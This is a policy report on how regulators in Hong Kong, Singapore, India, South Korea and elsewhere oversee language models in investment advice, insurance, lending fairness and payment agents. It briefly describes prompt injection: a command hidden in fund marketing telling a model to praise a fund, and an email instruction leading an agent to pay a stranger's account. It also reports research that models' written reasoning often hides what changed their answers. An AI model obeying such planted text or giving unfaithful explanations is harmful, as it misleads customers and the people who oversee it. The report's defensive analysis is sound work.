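The most important fact about the retired customer is that they need the money next year. High-yield bonds can fall sharply in a bad year, and this customer, unlike someone investing for longer, may not be able to wait for them to recover. A competent adviser asks when the customer will need the money before recommending a fund. A language model can ask too, but it may make a plausible recommendation well before it has enough information to make a suitable one.

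### The SFC's circular on language models

The SFC sets out its most detailed expectations in the November 2024 circular, which the consultancy ComplianceDirect reproduced in a newsletter. The circular applies to licensed corporations that use language models in their regulated activities, no matter who built the model, and firms may apply it in proportion to the risk. It has four core principles.

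First, senior management should make sure qualified people oversee the model from design to retirement. Business, risk, compliance and technology staff need relevant expertise. A broker may let another company in its group validate the fund assistant, but the broker stays responsible for the result.

Under the second principle, managing model risk, a broker should validate a model before approving it and again after any material change. Testing should cover the whole path from the client's question to the reply, including the search program and any filters. A broker that develops or customises the model should, where practicable, keep its developers separate from the people who validate and approve it. Adding retrieval counts as development, but adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, does not. A broker that buys a finished assistant and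 changes nothing therefore avoids some duties, but it still has to validate and monitor the product.

The third principle covers cybersecurity and data. The SFC warns of attacks that override a model's standing instructions. For example, someone could hide a command in a fund's marketing document telling the model to praise that fund. The SFC expects brokers to test for such attacks periodically, as far as practicable, and to be ready to suspend the model.

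The fourth principle deals with outside suppliers. When a supplier discloses little, the broker should do what it can to assess how the supplier manages model risk, and should assess whether the model's output is good enough for the broker's own use. The broker also needs a plan for keeping critical operations going if the supplier's service fails.

The SFC generally treats investment recommendations, advice and research as high-risk because faulty output could lead a firm to recommend unsuitable products or misinform investors. Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024) confirms that extra measures apply to these uses.

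| Measure | Other uses | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and monitoring | Before approval, after material changes and during use | The same, with factual accuracy raised to a level that fits the use |
| Human review | In proportion to risk | A person checks the output for factual accuracy before the client receives it |
| Reworded questions | No specific test | Tests of whether the output holds up when the wording changes |
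| Warning that the client is dealing with AI, which may be inaccurate | Prominent in the client interface | Every time the client uses it |
| Telling the SFC | General licensing rules | A reminder of those rules, and encouragement to discuss plans early |

The SFC asks the human reviewer to check factual accuracy, so a reviewer could confirm the bond fund's yield, holdings and charges without noticing that the customer needs the money next year. The Code's suitability duty fills this gap only if the broker also tells reviewers to check suitability and shows them the customer's profile, because they can't judge suitability from the final reply alone.

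The SFC reminded firms that existing rules require them to notify it of significant changes in their business or services, generally within seven business days after the change. It did not create an approval process for language models. A broker that has always employed human advisers could argue that adding an AI assistant is not a significant change. Relying on that argument without asking first would be unwise, since the SFC encourages firms to discuss high-risk uses while they are still planning them.

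The circular applies less clearly to a tool that only briefs advisers. The SFC's examples involve providing recommendations or research to clients, whereas here an adviser stands between the tool and the client. But the SFC also expects firms to identify high-risk uses by the harm a wrong output could do to clients. If advisers usually read the tool's suggestions aloud to clients, the broker should treat it much like an assistant that talks to clients directly.

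### What the SFC has added since

The SFC has supplemented the circular without replacing it. In March 2026 it joined the HKMA, the Insurance Authority and the pensions regulator in expanding the generative AI sandbox. HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026) announced the expansion to banks, brokers, insurers, insurance brokers and pension trustees.

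On 2 June 2026 the SFC issued another circular, on cyberattacks that use AI. Charltons' *New SFC Requirements for Cybersecurity to Counter AI-enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) linked the circular to the growing risk from frontier models. According to Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks*, the circular reminded firms to follow the 2024 principles and the notification rules for high-risk uses.

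According to 卢, the SFC's chief executive, Julia Leung, said in November 2026 that people could not practically review every intermediate step an AI agent takes, and that the SFC would develop principles-based guidance for more autonomous uses. Firms could begin by giving agents more freedom in minor, reversible work, such as back-office processing, but investment advice would need stricter safeguards.

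The SFC also said that month that controls should match an application's authority and potential impact, and that a person need not approve every output or action, as 卢 reported. This seems to conflict with the 2024 circular, which expects a person to check high-risk output before the client sees it. The two positions are compatible if the SFC means that a reviewer can skip the steps leading to a recommendation but must still check the recommendation itself. Until the SFC clarifies this, a broker should assume that the 2024 expectation still applies to advice.

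### Automated advice in Singapore, India and South Korea

Firms gave automated advice long before they had language models. *MAS issues guidelines for providers of digital advisory services* (Hamblin, 2018) describes the usual process, in which the client enters an amount to invest and answers questions about risk tolerance, objectives and time horizon, and the software analyses the answers. These "robo-advisers" mostly use fixed rules to choose among a few portfolios, so a tester can try every combination of answers.

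MAS wanted more people to have access to digital advice because it costs less, according to Finextra's *Singapore eases rules for robo advisors*. MAS's October 2018 guidelines expect firms to govern and supervise their algorithms closely, but allow them to advise clients with little or no human involvement. Fintech News Singapore's *MAS issues guidelines to facilitate provision of digital advisory services* reported that MAS also eased licensing for digital advisers that manage retail investors' money. A firm without the usual track record could qualify if it kept to diversified portfolios of simple funds and met other conditions.

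Singapore's approach is to check the system and a sample of its advice. OpenGov Asia reported that MAS's 2017 proposals asked digital advisers to control who could change an algorithm, to be able to suspend advice on finding an error or bias, and to have a qualified human adviser review a sample of completed transactions. CMS's *Singapore Regulating Robo advisors* noted MAS's concern that one fault in an algorithm would affect every customer who used it. With a language model, an error may also affect only the customers who word a question in a particular way, and a small sample could easily miss them.

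MAS's guidelines do not exclude language models, but they are written for algorithms whose method the firm can explain. A firm that replaces its questionnaire with a free-form chat would struggle to show that the assistant always collects the information the MAS notice requires. The firm could solve this by having ordinary software block any recommendation until the customer has answered every required question.

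India relies more on disclosure. Under SEBI's December 2024 amendments, investment advisers and research analysts who use AI must tell clients the extent of that use, however small. They are also responsible for the advice or research. Under SEBI's January 2025 guidelines, advisers should make the disclosure when they sign the client agreement, and again later if needed.

This disclosure helps clients choose an adviser but tells them little about whether a particular recommendation is sound. An adviser could use the same disclosure for years while the software takes over more of the work. The rule also leaves out many customers, because Indian banks often sell mutual funds as distributors. SEBI exempts distributors from registering as advisers when their advice is incidental to selling funds, so a bank acting only in that role would not have to make the disclosure for its fund assistant.

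South Korea tests automated advisers before they can manage or advise on clients' money without a human adviser. Koscom, a technology company owned mainly by the Korean stock exchange, has run the tests for the financial authorities since 2016. A firm runs its algorithm with real money for several months, using portfolios for different levels of risk. Reviewers check that the algorithm profiles investors, diversifies their holdings and rebalances when needed, and that its systems are secure.

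A few months of returns are almost no evidence of investment skill, since they depend mostly on luck and the market. Koscom's test is better at finding software that breaks down, ignores a client's risk profile or puts everything into one holding. The test would be hard to use for a language model, because the firm might replace the model before the trial ended. Koscom could still test the part of the system that selects investments and leave the firm to test the part that talks to clients.

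### Insurance

An unsuitable life policy can be harder to get out of than an unsuitable fund. In the early years of a savings plan with life cover, a customer who cancels often gets back much less than the premiums paid. Hong Kong gives buyers a 21-day cooling-off period, but this helps only those who discover the mistake quickly.

Hong Kong's Insurance Authority does not appear to have published an equivalent of the SFC circular, but it expects insurers and intermediaries to analyse a customer's financial needs before recommending most life policies, including the customer's objectives, income and ability to keep paying premiums. If the fund assistant suggests a savings plan after hearing only that the customer wants "something safe", the seller has skipped this analysis, even if the assistant described the plan accurately.

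The gap between investments and insurance is smaller in Singapore, where the Financial Advisers Act covers life policies and MAS's AI Guidelines will apply to both insurers and banks. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published an *Application Paper on the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. It explains how existing insurance principles on governance, fairness and transparency apply to AI, but it creates no new standard, so each supervisor decides how to use it.

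### What studies have found about the advice

Research on language models' investment advice is more encouraging than the warnings suggest, although the models tested are now at least a year old. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf, Meiler and Streich, 2025) tested 32 models by asking them to recommend portfolios for 64 imaginary investors, who differed in risk tolerance, ability to bear losses, home country, gender, experience and interest in sustainable investing. The models generally adjusted the risk to suit the investor, and the portfolios' past performance was similar to that of professionally managed ones. The study found no sign of gender discrimination, but some models favoured investments from the investor's home country.

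These investors came with complete profiles, which removes the hardest part of the job, finding out what the customer wants. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) tested that part with 64 people, who used advisers built on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The software often matched human advisers, but it struggled when people's wishes conflicted. For example, a retired customer might want a high income and no risk of loss. When the software misunderstood someone's preferences, its advice had little effect or steered the person towards unsuitable investments.

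Participants were also poor judges of the advice. They preferred an adviser with an extroverted manner and trusted it more, even though its advice was worse. The SFC's repeated warnings would probably have done little to prevent this. A firm that judged its assistant by customer satisfaction would have chosen the worse version. The suitability duties in Hong Kong and Singapore directly cover poor advice, and having a qualified adviser review a sample, as MAS proposed in 2017, would be a practical way to find it.

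Investment advice can also be poor without containing a false statement. In *Biased Echoes* (2025), Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann examined language models' investment advice in four studies. The recommended portfolios were riskier on all five measures: they were concentrated in particular countries and industries, followed recent trends, relied more on active investing and cost more. Changing the instructions to reduce these biases helped only partly.

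A reviewer checking facts under the SFC's circular would probably have approved these portfolios. Validating the model for its intended use, which the SFC also requires, is more likely to have exposed the pattern, because a validator can compare hundreds of recommendations at once. In Singapore, the digital advice guidelines would require the firm that governs the algorithm to do the same work. Neither check will succeed unless someone decides beforehand how much concentration or cost is too much.

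Models used for investment research also have biases. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave models balanced evidence for buying and selling shares. Most favoured large companies and going against the market trend, and they often kept to their first judgment when given evidence against it. A broker could detect the bias towards certain investments during validation. To detect the resistance to new evidence, it would need to go beyond the SFC's rewording test and change the evidence, to see whether the recommendation changes when it should.

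In the largest study of consistency, Wang and Wang (2025) ran finance and accounting tasks 50 times each on three OpenAI models, producing more than 3.4 million outputs. They did not test personal advice. Simple classification was almost perfectly repeatable, while complex tasks varied more. The SFC's rewording test is therefore especially relevant to advice, a complex task with many acceptable answers. Two suitable portfolios needn't match, so testers should look for changes in risk level or time horizon and ignore differences in wording.

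In 2025, the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and other consumer matters to six AI tools, whose overall scores ranged from 55% to 71%. One question wrongly assumed that people could put £25,000 a year into a type of tax-free account, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not correct the mistake. A reviewer at a broker could have caught the error by looking up the limit, which is the check the SFC wants before high-risk output reaches a client.

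### Human review and cheap advice

Human review costs money, and the cost falls most heavily on customers with little to invest. Suppose an assistant produces 10,000 recommendations a month and an employee needs 15 minutes to check each one against the customer's profile. The checks would take 2,500 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 16 people. At US$40 an hour, each check costs US$10, which is 0.02% of a US$50,000 investment but 5% of a US$200 investment.

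DigiconAsia said the SFC's extra measures may raise compliance costs for high-risk uses. A firm might respond by offering the assistant only to wealthier clients, who already have advisers. Other customers may turn to public chatbots, as many bank customers in Hong Kong already use AI to help plan their finances. The circular does not cover the developers of these chatbots because they are not licensed corporations. The extra measures could therefore leave some investors with less protection, although nobody seems to have measured how many.

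Human advice is not a very high standard either. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained testers to financial advisers in the United States. The advisers often encouraged them to chase past returns and buy actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the testers already held cheap, diversified portfolios. Language models made some of the same mistakes in the 2025 experiments, and a human reviewer with the same habits might approve them.

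The case for human review is still strong when a mistake could cost someone their savings. Customers can't reliably judge the advice themselves, and an assistant can repeat one mistake to thousands of people before any of them loses money. An adviser who reads the retired customer's profile has a good chance of noticing the problem with the bond fund, because it concerns one obvious fact. Reviewers miss errors, as the experiments with doctors showed, but a US$10 check on a US$50,000 investment doesn't have to catch every error to be worthwhile.

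For small sums in low-cost, diversified funds, Singapore's system of limiting the products and reviewing a sample seems the better trade-off. Customers can lose only a modest amount, and without the service they would probably get no advice. The limit should depend on the share of a customer's savings as well as the amount, since US$2,000 may be all a customer has.

A firm could also have the language model ask the questions and explain the result in the customer's own language, while ordinary software with fixed rules chooses from a short list of funds. Testers could then check every possible choice, although the model might still explain a sound choice badly. In Hong Kong, it is unclear whether an employee would have to read each explanation before the client does. The SFC could settle this in its next guidance, and the answer would largely determine whether Hong Kong brokers can afford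 to advise small investors this way.

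## Credit decisions: fairness and explanation

Loan applicants cannot simply reject a lender's decision as they could a fund assistant's advice, and to challenge it they need to know the real reason for it. Supervisors also need to be able to tell whether a lender treats some groups of applicants unfairly. Language models make both the reason and any unfair treatment harder to identify, and lenders will probably use these models more. In November 2026, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong named financing for small and medium-sized businesses as one of Singapore's three national AI missions for finance (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*).

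### Three jobs in one loan application

Suppose a market trader applies for a $20,000 loan and uploads six months of bank statements. A language model can do three jobs on this application.

The first is extracting data, which means copying figures such as monthly takings, rent and loan repayments into the lender's system. An employee can check the model's work against the statements. The model might, for example, record the trader's monthly payments to a wholesaler as loan repayments. The lender can measure such errors by running the model on statements that staff have already read and counting the errors separately for each language and type of document.

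The model can also influence the decision by describing the applicant to a credit officer, recommending a refusal or supplying a number that goes into the credit score. These outputs are harder to check because the statements contain no right answer to compare them with. The statements may show that the trader's takings vary by 40% from month to month, but calling that income "unstable" is a judgement. The model may rate a trader's income less favourably than that of a consultant whose fees vary just as much.

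Finally, the model can write the letter that explains the decision. The lender has already decided by then, but a bad letter can stop the applicant from discovering that a refusal was a mistake.

A supplier may sell all three functions as one product, and the boundaries between them are unclear. Whether a transfer from the trader's brother counts as income could decide the application, even though it looks like data entry. A lender that approves a model only for extraction should therefore write down rules for such cases or have an employee handle them.

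Lenders seem to have first used generative AI for less sensitive work. Banks in the HKMA's 2024 survey reported no use of it in credit assessment, though some later tried this in the sandbox.

### Why a fluent letter can give the wrong reason

Many lenders calculate the score itself with older software, which is easier to explain. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, MAS's 2024 review, describes models built from series of decision trees as explainable because a bank can extract the relative importance of each input. But an input's importance across all applicants does not explain why one applicant was refused. Income may matter most on average and still have little to do with the trader's result.

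To find the reason for a particular refusal, the lender has to work out what would have changed it. Suppose the lender approves scores of 620 or more and the trader scores 590. Loan repayments lowered the trader's score by 50 points, irregular income by 15 and a recent change of address by 10. Without the repayments, the trader would have scored 640 and received the loan. Without the other two problems, the score would have been 615, still too low. The repayments are therefore the main reason.

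Suppose the lender gives a language model the application and the decision to refuse it, and asks for a letter. The model has no access to the points, so it gives a plausible reason, which for a market trader could be irregular income. If the real reason was something else, the trader might spend a year trying to even out the stall's takings, then apply again and be refused again.

The problem is worse if the language model made the recommendation itself, because there are no points to look up. The model can be asked for its reasons, but the explanation it generates may not match what affected the recommendation. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that were asked to predict loan defaults and explain their predictions. The explanations often disagreed with a statistical estimate of how much each input had moved the prediction.

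In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic found a similar gap outside lending. They added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but a lender would need its own evidence before trusting a newer model's explanations.

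A safer design is to have the scoring software pass on the factors that lowered the applicant's score the most, and to use the language model only to put them into plain words. Another program or an employee can then check that the letter names those factors and no others.

The letter should also include the figures. If it gives only "existing commitments" as the reason, it describes the score correctly, but the trader can't spot the extraction error. If it lists loan repayments of $1,200 a month, the trader can reply that the $1,200 went to a wholesaler and send the invoices.

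Where a language model directly influences the decision, the lender can change one fact in the application and compare the results. It should run each version many times because the output varies. If the model recommends approval in two of 20 runs with the repayments and 17 of 20 without them, the repayments probably matter. This takes more computation than asking the model for a reason, but it tests the effect of the repayments on the recommendation.

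### Two meanings of a fair decision

A lender may refuse one group more often than another even if every letter is accurate. This can be fair under one common definition of fairness and unfair under another.

Demographic parity compares approval rates. A lender meets it if it approves the same share of applicants in each group:

P(approved | Group A) = P(approved | Group B)

Here P means probability, and the vertical line means "given that the applicant belongs to".

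Equal opportunity compares only the applicants who would repay. A lender meets it if it approves the same share of these good payers in each group:

P(approved | would repay, Group A) = P(approved | would repay, Group B)

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 700 | 500 |
| Good payers approved | 560 | 400 |
| Other applicants approved | 40 | 50 |
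| Total approved | 600 | 450 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 45% |
| Share of good payers approved | 80% | 80% |
| Share of approved loans that fail | 6.7% | 11.1% |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity because a good payer has an 80% chance of approval in either group. It fails demographic parity because the groups' approval rates differ by 15 percentage points. Group B's approval rate is 0.75 of Group A's, below the "four-fifths" ratio of 0.80 from United States hiring guidelines. arc42's *Credit scoring fairness*, a sample specification for software engineers, uses that ratio and also limits the gap in approval rates to 10 points overall and five points among good payers. The lender would fail the first two tests and pass the third.

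The lender could reach the 0.80 ratio by approving 30 more people in Group B. If half of them repaid, it would approve 83% of good payers in Group B and 80% in Group A, so it would no longer meet equal opportunity. It could also reach the ratio by refusing 38 more people in Group A, which would help nobody in Group B.

Equal approval rates would require 150 more loans in Group B. The lender has refused only 100 good payers in that group, so at least 50 of the new loans would go to people who could not repay. Those loans could harm the borrowers, because a default can lead to debt collection and a damaged credit record.

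Equal opportunity has its own weaknesses. It takes the difference in repayment as given, although Group B may repay less often because lenders have charged its members higher interest or kept them from building a credit history. It also depends on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender can't observe. The lender has to estimate this from similar borrowers, or approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

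A third approach is to compare approval rates only among applicants with similar incomes, jobs and credit histories. This can hide a language model's earlier mistakes. If the model wrongly described many traders' incomes as unstable, the lender would compare those traders with people whose incomes really are unstable and find no difference in approval rates.

Guidance that asks for "fair outcomes" without defining them therefore leaves the most important question open. In the example, the lender could cite the 80% to defend its record and a consumer group could cite the 0.75 to attack it, and both would have their arithmetic right.

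A supervisor doesn't have to choose one definition for every product. ACPR (2026), France's supervisor of banks and insurers, concluded in a discussion paper that the choice of measures and thresholds depends on the use, the data and the aim, so it can't be entirely standardised. A supervisor can still ask every lender to report both measures, say which one it aims to satisfy and explain why. For ordinary commercial loans, equal opportunity seems the better main target because it protects the people most clearly harmed by an unfair refusal. A large gap in approval rates should still prompt the lender to look for errors in its data.

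*I think this is fair* (2025) points out that fairness thresholds set by law or by AI experts may not match what people with a stake in the decision expect, and that few researchers have asked them.

### Singapore's Veritas method

Singapore has done more than most Asian jurisdictions to turn fairness into specific steps for firms. Its FEAT principles, reprinted in FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, include four on fairness. Under these, firms should justify any systematic disadvantage to a group, justify their use of personal attributes, regularly review their data and models for accuracy and unintentional bias, and check that decisions turn out as intended.

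These principles do not define "systematically disadvantaged". In 2019 MAS announced Veritas, a project to help firms apply them, and formed a consortium of banks, insurers and technology companies. Its first phase, in 2020, covered credit scoring and customer marketing. An official in MAS's AI office, Li (2021), in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, set out the five parts of the resulting assessment:

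| Part | Task | Applied to the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Describe the system's objectives and context | State who may gain or lose, and which measure of fairness the lender has chosen |
| B | Examine data and models for unintended bias | Check whether the summaries treat traders more harshly than consultants |
| C | Measure disadvantage | Calculate the 0.75 ratio and the 80% approval of good payers |
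| D | Justify the use of personal attributes | Explain why the model needs age or marital status, if it uses them |
| E | Examine monitoring | Set limits for both measures and decide who acts when the lender exceeds them |

The people responsible for the system answer 18 questions, and an independent assessor judges how well the system meets the fairness principles. Most importantly, the lender has to commit to a definition of fairness, preferably while designing the system. McCalman (2021), whose institute helped to develop the method, argued in *Assessing AI fairness in finance* that an assessment for many kinds of AI cannot impose one measure of fairness, because each measure reflects a different ethical view. The lender therefore states its view, and the assessor checks whether the evidence supports the lender's claim to have met it.

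This makes it easier to see where people disagree. In the worked example, the assessor could confirm that the lender approves 80% of good payers in both groups, but someone else could still argue that the lender should have chosen demographic parity. Outsiders can make that argument only after seeing the lender's choice, which lenders rarely publish. McCalman hoped that firms would share at least parts of their assessments with the public. The consortium built its own published case studies on synthetic or open data because banks wanted to keep information about their real systems confidential.

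The Veritas method starts from harms and benefits, so lenders have to consider how a refusal affects different people. Most fairness measures count every refusal equally, but a refusal may only inconvenience a wealthy applicant, while the market trader may lose the stall. Veritas offers no formula for weighing such differences, and a convincing one would be hard to write.

The consortium, which by then had 27 members, published five white papers in February 2022, including an improved fairness method and a checklist for developers, Mondo Visione reported. Open-source software released with them automates some of the calculations. The credit-scoring example in PyPI's *Veritas Toolkit* uses equal opportunity as its fairness measure and compares applicants by sex and marital status. It can also show how much accuracy a lender would lose for a fairer result. The example sets a fairness threshold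 of 0.43. If that is the largest gap allowed, the setting would permit a 43-percentage-point difference in approval rates between men and women who would repay, so a lender should not copy it.

The consortium, which then had 31 members, released a second version of the software in June 2023 (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*, 2023). It was meant to help firms do assessments against all four FEAT principles. MAS also examined whether some firms' policies and governance met the fairness principle, and made recommendations (IAPP's *Singapore financial regulator reviews AI fairness principles*).

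Veritas is voluntary, and the consortium designed it before lenders had language models that could read bank statements. ACPR warns that methods for finding bias in traditional predictive models do not transfer directly to generative AI. Lenders can still apply Part C by checking final approvals, whatever system produced them. Part B is harder to apply because a credit score has a fixed list of inputs, while a language model may respond to a surname, a spelling mistake or the name of a neighbourhood anywhere in a document.

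Under MAS's 2025 draft Guidelines, according to Baker McKenzie, each firm should define for itself what counts as a "fair" outcome and have controls to find and reduce harmful bias. The firm would also decide how much explanation a use needs, based on how far it relies on AI for the final decision and how much the decision affects customers, both of which should be high for a loan refusal.

### What a refused applicant can demand

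Some of the strongest protections for applicants come from lending and privacy laws that have nothing specific to say about generative AI.

| Jurisdiction | Bias | Explanation | Review or challenge | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Firm should justify systematic disadvantage | On request: the data used and its effect | Enquiry, appeal and review | Voluntary principles |
| Hong Kong | Objective, consistent, ethical and fair outcomes | On request, where appropriate: types of data and factors | Enquiry and request for review | Circular |
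| South Korea | Fairness expectations in voluntary guidelines | Whether the evaluation was automated, its result, main criteria and data | Submit new information, correct data and ask for a new evaluation | Statute, except on bias |
| Mainland China | Fair decisions, with no unreasonable differences in terms | On request, for decisions with a major effect | Refuse a decision made only by automated means | Statute |
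| India | Banks may not discriminate by sex, caste or religion | Banks must give the main reasons in writing | Complaint to the lender, then often to an ombudsman | Binding RBI rules |
| Indonesia | Fair treatment of consumers | Reason for a refusal, with exceptions | Object to a decision made only by automated means | Regulation and statute |

Under Singapore's principles, a firm that reviews a decision should consider verified information that the applicant provides, such as the wholesaler's invoices. The applicant can also get a clear explanation of how the data affected the decision, but only on request, and many people who are refused credit will not know that they can ask.

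The HKMA's consumer protection principles of November 2019 are similar. In them, the HKMA also asks banks to allow for manual intervention where it could prevent an irresponsible lending decision. Hong Kong's discrimination laws forbid lenders from treating people worse because of their sex, race, disability or family status. These laws do not cover occupation, so a bank that refused every market trader would answer mainly to the HKMA.

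South Korea gives applicants the most specific right to contest an automated evaluation. Under its Credit Information Act, as amended in 2020, people can ask a lender or credit bureau whether it evaluated them automatically, and request the result, the main criteria and an outline of the data it used. They can also submit information in their favour, have inaccurate data corrected or deleted, and ask for a new evaluation. The trader could use this procedure to have the false loan repayments removed and get a new score, although the lender may refuse a request in some circumstances. The right applies whether or not the lending model counts as high-impact under the AI Basic Act.

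The Korean right has the same limit as Indonesia's right to object. The Act defines an automated evaluation as one in which no employee takes part, so the right may not cover a refusal that an officer signs after reading a model's summary.

China's law has much the same gap. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and bans unreasonable differences in prices and other terms. These rules cover a loan's interest rate as well as its approval. A person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests, and can refuse to accept a decision made only by automated means. A refused applicant could therefore ask for an employee to reconsider the case, but can't make the lender approve the loan. Officials can fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the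 previous year's turnover for serious violations, far more than the maximum under South Korea's AI Basic Act.

These laws protect people best when a machine decides alone, but errors in the data an AI extracts or the summaries it writes can mislead a human officer just as easily. A better test would be whether the AI's output could have changed the decision. Lenders would then have to explain more decisions, including some in which the model played a minor part, but they could limit the extra work by giving full explanations only for refusals and worse terms.

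India's older rules avoid this problem because they apply regardless of how the bank reached its decision. The RBI's 2003 fair practices rules for banks forbid discrimination by sex, caste or religion in lending, and require banks to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal in writing. A bank would breach these rules if its language model gave an applicant a plausible but invented reason.

The RBI's digital lending directions of May 2025 cover loans made through apps and websites, including those of finance companies. A lender must collect information about the borrower, including age, occupation and income, and assess creditworthiness in a way that auditors can check. The borrower can complain to the lender and, if it doesn't resolve the complaint within 30 days, to the RBI's ombudsman. The ombudsman generally does not review a lender's commercial judgement, so a complaint that the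 lender gave a false reason or used wrong data is more likely to succeed than one about the refusal itself. The RBI's draft on model risk would add to lenders' duties if it becomes binding.

Since 2013, the consumer protection regulations of Indonesia's OJK have also required firms to tell applicants whether they have accepted, delayed or refused an application and, with some exceptions, why. This rule applies even when an officer signs the decision, so it can help applicants who cannot use the right to object under the data protection law.

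None of these rights guarantees a useful review. If the reviewing officer reads only the model's summary, the trader's income will look just as unstable the second time. The officer needs the original statements, the applicant's new evidence and the authority to change the decision. A lender can check whether reviews work by tracking the share of refusals they overturn, although a rate near zero could mean either that the first decisions were excellent or that officers are repeating them.

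### What experiments have found about language models in lending

Research on language models in lending has grown quickly, but very little of it measures fairness among Asian borrowers.

The most relevant Asian evidence concerns accuracy. In *Unleashing the Power of Text for Credit Default Prediction*, Wu, Dong, Li and Shi (2025) had ChatGPT analyse and rewrite assessments that loan officers in China had written about borrowers, then trained other models to predict defaults. Adding text to the usual financial data improved the predictions. ChatGPT's versions improved them more than the officers' originals and, in most cases, also produced higher simulated profits. The experiment supports using a language model to help officers interpret written information, but it did not establish whether the rewritten text helped or harmed particular groups of borrowers.

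The studies of bias come mostly from the United States. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave language models simulated mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's race. The racial gaps in the models' decisions were larger than those in historical lending. Adjusting the models' internal calculations cut the gap by 33% on average and by up to 70%, without making the models less accurate overall. This method requires access to the inside of the model, which a bank that rents one from a supplier rarely has.

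In an earlier experiment, Bowen and colleagues (2024) varied the race and credit score on real American mortgage applications. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of a model's approval. A simpler remedy, telling the model to avoid bias, almost removed the gap in approvals. A bank can add such an instruction quickly but should test the effect itself, since changing the model or prompt could bring the gap back.

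The format of the data can also affect fairness. In *Accept or Deny?* (2025), Azime and colleagues tested language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, converting the same records into several text formats. Some formats made the predictions more accurate but widened the differences between groups. Showing the models a few solved examples improved their performance by 4.9% to 59.6%, with no consistent effect on fairness. A lender that redesigns its application form may therefore need to repeat its fairness tests, even if the questions stay the same.

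Researchers are also starting to measure fairness on real loan portfolios. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. It compared a traditional statistical model with two kinds of machine learning, with and without corrections for bias, and measured demographic parity and equal opportunity. The models predicted defaults and generated no text. An Asian supervisor could ask lenders for the same two measures, then compare approvals before and after the lenders introduced language models.

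No published study appears to do this with Asian loan applications. Results from the United States are a poor substitute because the traits that could lead to unfair treatment are different. In India, a surname can reveal caste or religion. In Hong Kong, an address may suggest that someone lives in a subdivided flat, and in mainland China, an identity document shows where the holder's household is registered.

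Some evidence supports the concern about caste. In 2025, MIT Technology Review tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 105 sentences about caste, each with a missing word, and the model chose the stereotypical word in 80 of them. Completing a sentence is very different from assessing a loan, and OpenAI has since released newer models, but an Indian bank would be unwise to assume that surnames make no difference.

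A bank could use a paired test to check whether surnames affect its model's credit recommendations. It would take 1,000 real applications, remove identifying details, and make two copies of each that differ only in the surname. Some pairs will get different recommendations by chance because the model's output varies, so the bank should check whether one surname does worse more often. Suppose 60 pairs differ. If surnames have no effect, each surname should do worse in about 30 of them. A split of 45 to 15 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 such tests, so it would be strong evidence of bias.

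This surname test is inexpensive, and the bank can run it before loans are repaid or default. But it would not detect a model that treats both surnames alike yet misreads the bank statements of people who trade in cash. To find that error, the bank also has to compare the model's figures with the original documents and follow up on the traders it refused.

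## AI agents that act for customers

A biased loan summary or a wrong fee causes harm when a person acts on it, whereas an AI agent takes the action itself. If the fee chatbot misquotes the cost of sending rent to Perth, the customer can still check the fee schedule before paying. If an agent sends the rent to the wrong account number, the money may reach a stranger within seconds.

Banks in Asia still use agents mostly for internal work, but some customers have already given their own agents the passwords to their bank accounts. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised against this in November 2026 because customers have too little protection if the agent goes wrong, according to *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026). Supervisors therefore have to consider customers' own agents as well as those that banks provide.

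### Why checking answers is no longer enough

Correcting errors after the fact works badly for payments. With a chatbot, a bank can sample replies each week, find a fault and write to everyone who was told the wrong fee. But if an agent makes 50,000 payments a month and gets 1% of them wrong, the bank has to ask up to 500 recipients to return the money, and some will have spent it.

Errors also build up over a task. To pay an invoice, an agent might take ten steps, such as opening the email, finding the amount and converting the currency. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes all ten correctly about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Agents sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, so the real rate may be higher, but the bank has to test whole tasks to find out.

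Criminals also gain more from deceiving an agent than from deceiving a chatbot, which would only write a bad reply. An agent that reads the customer's email may find a hidden instruction to pay a different account, and if it obeys, it could empty the customer's account.

In one respect, though, a payment is easier to check than a reply, because it consists of a few fixed items, such as the payee, account, amount and date. Ordinary software can compare each item with a rule before any money moves. An IMF note on agents in payments separates three layers: forming the customer's intention and planning the work, authorising and controlling the payment, and settling it. A language model is most useful in the first layer, which involves interpreting what the customer wants. The other two layers must produce the same result every time they are given the same input.

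Investment orders fall in between. Software can stop an agent from putting more than $5,000 into a bond fund, but it can't easily assess whether a retired customer should own the fund at all.

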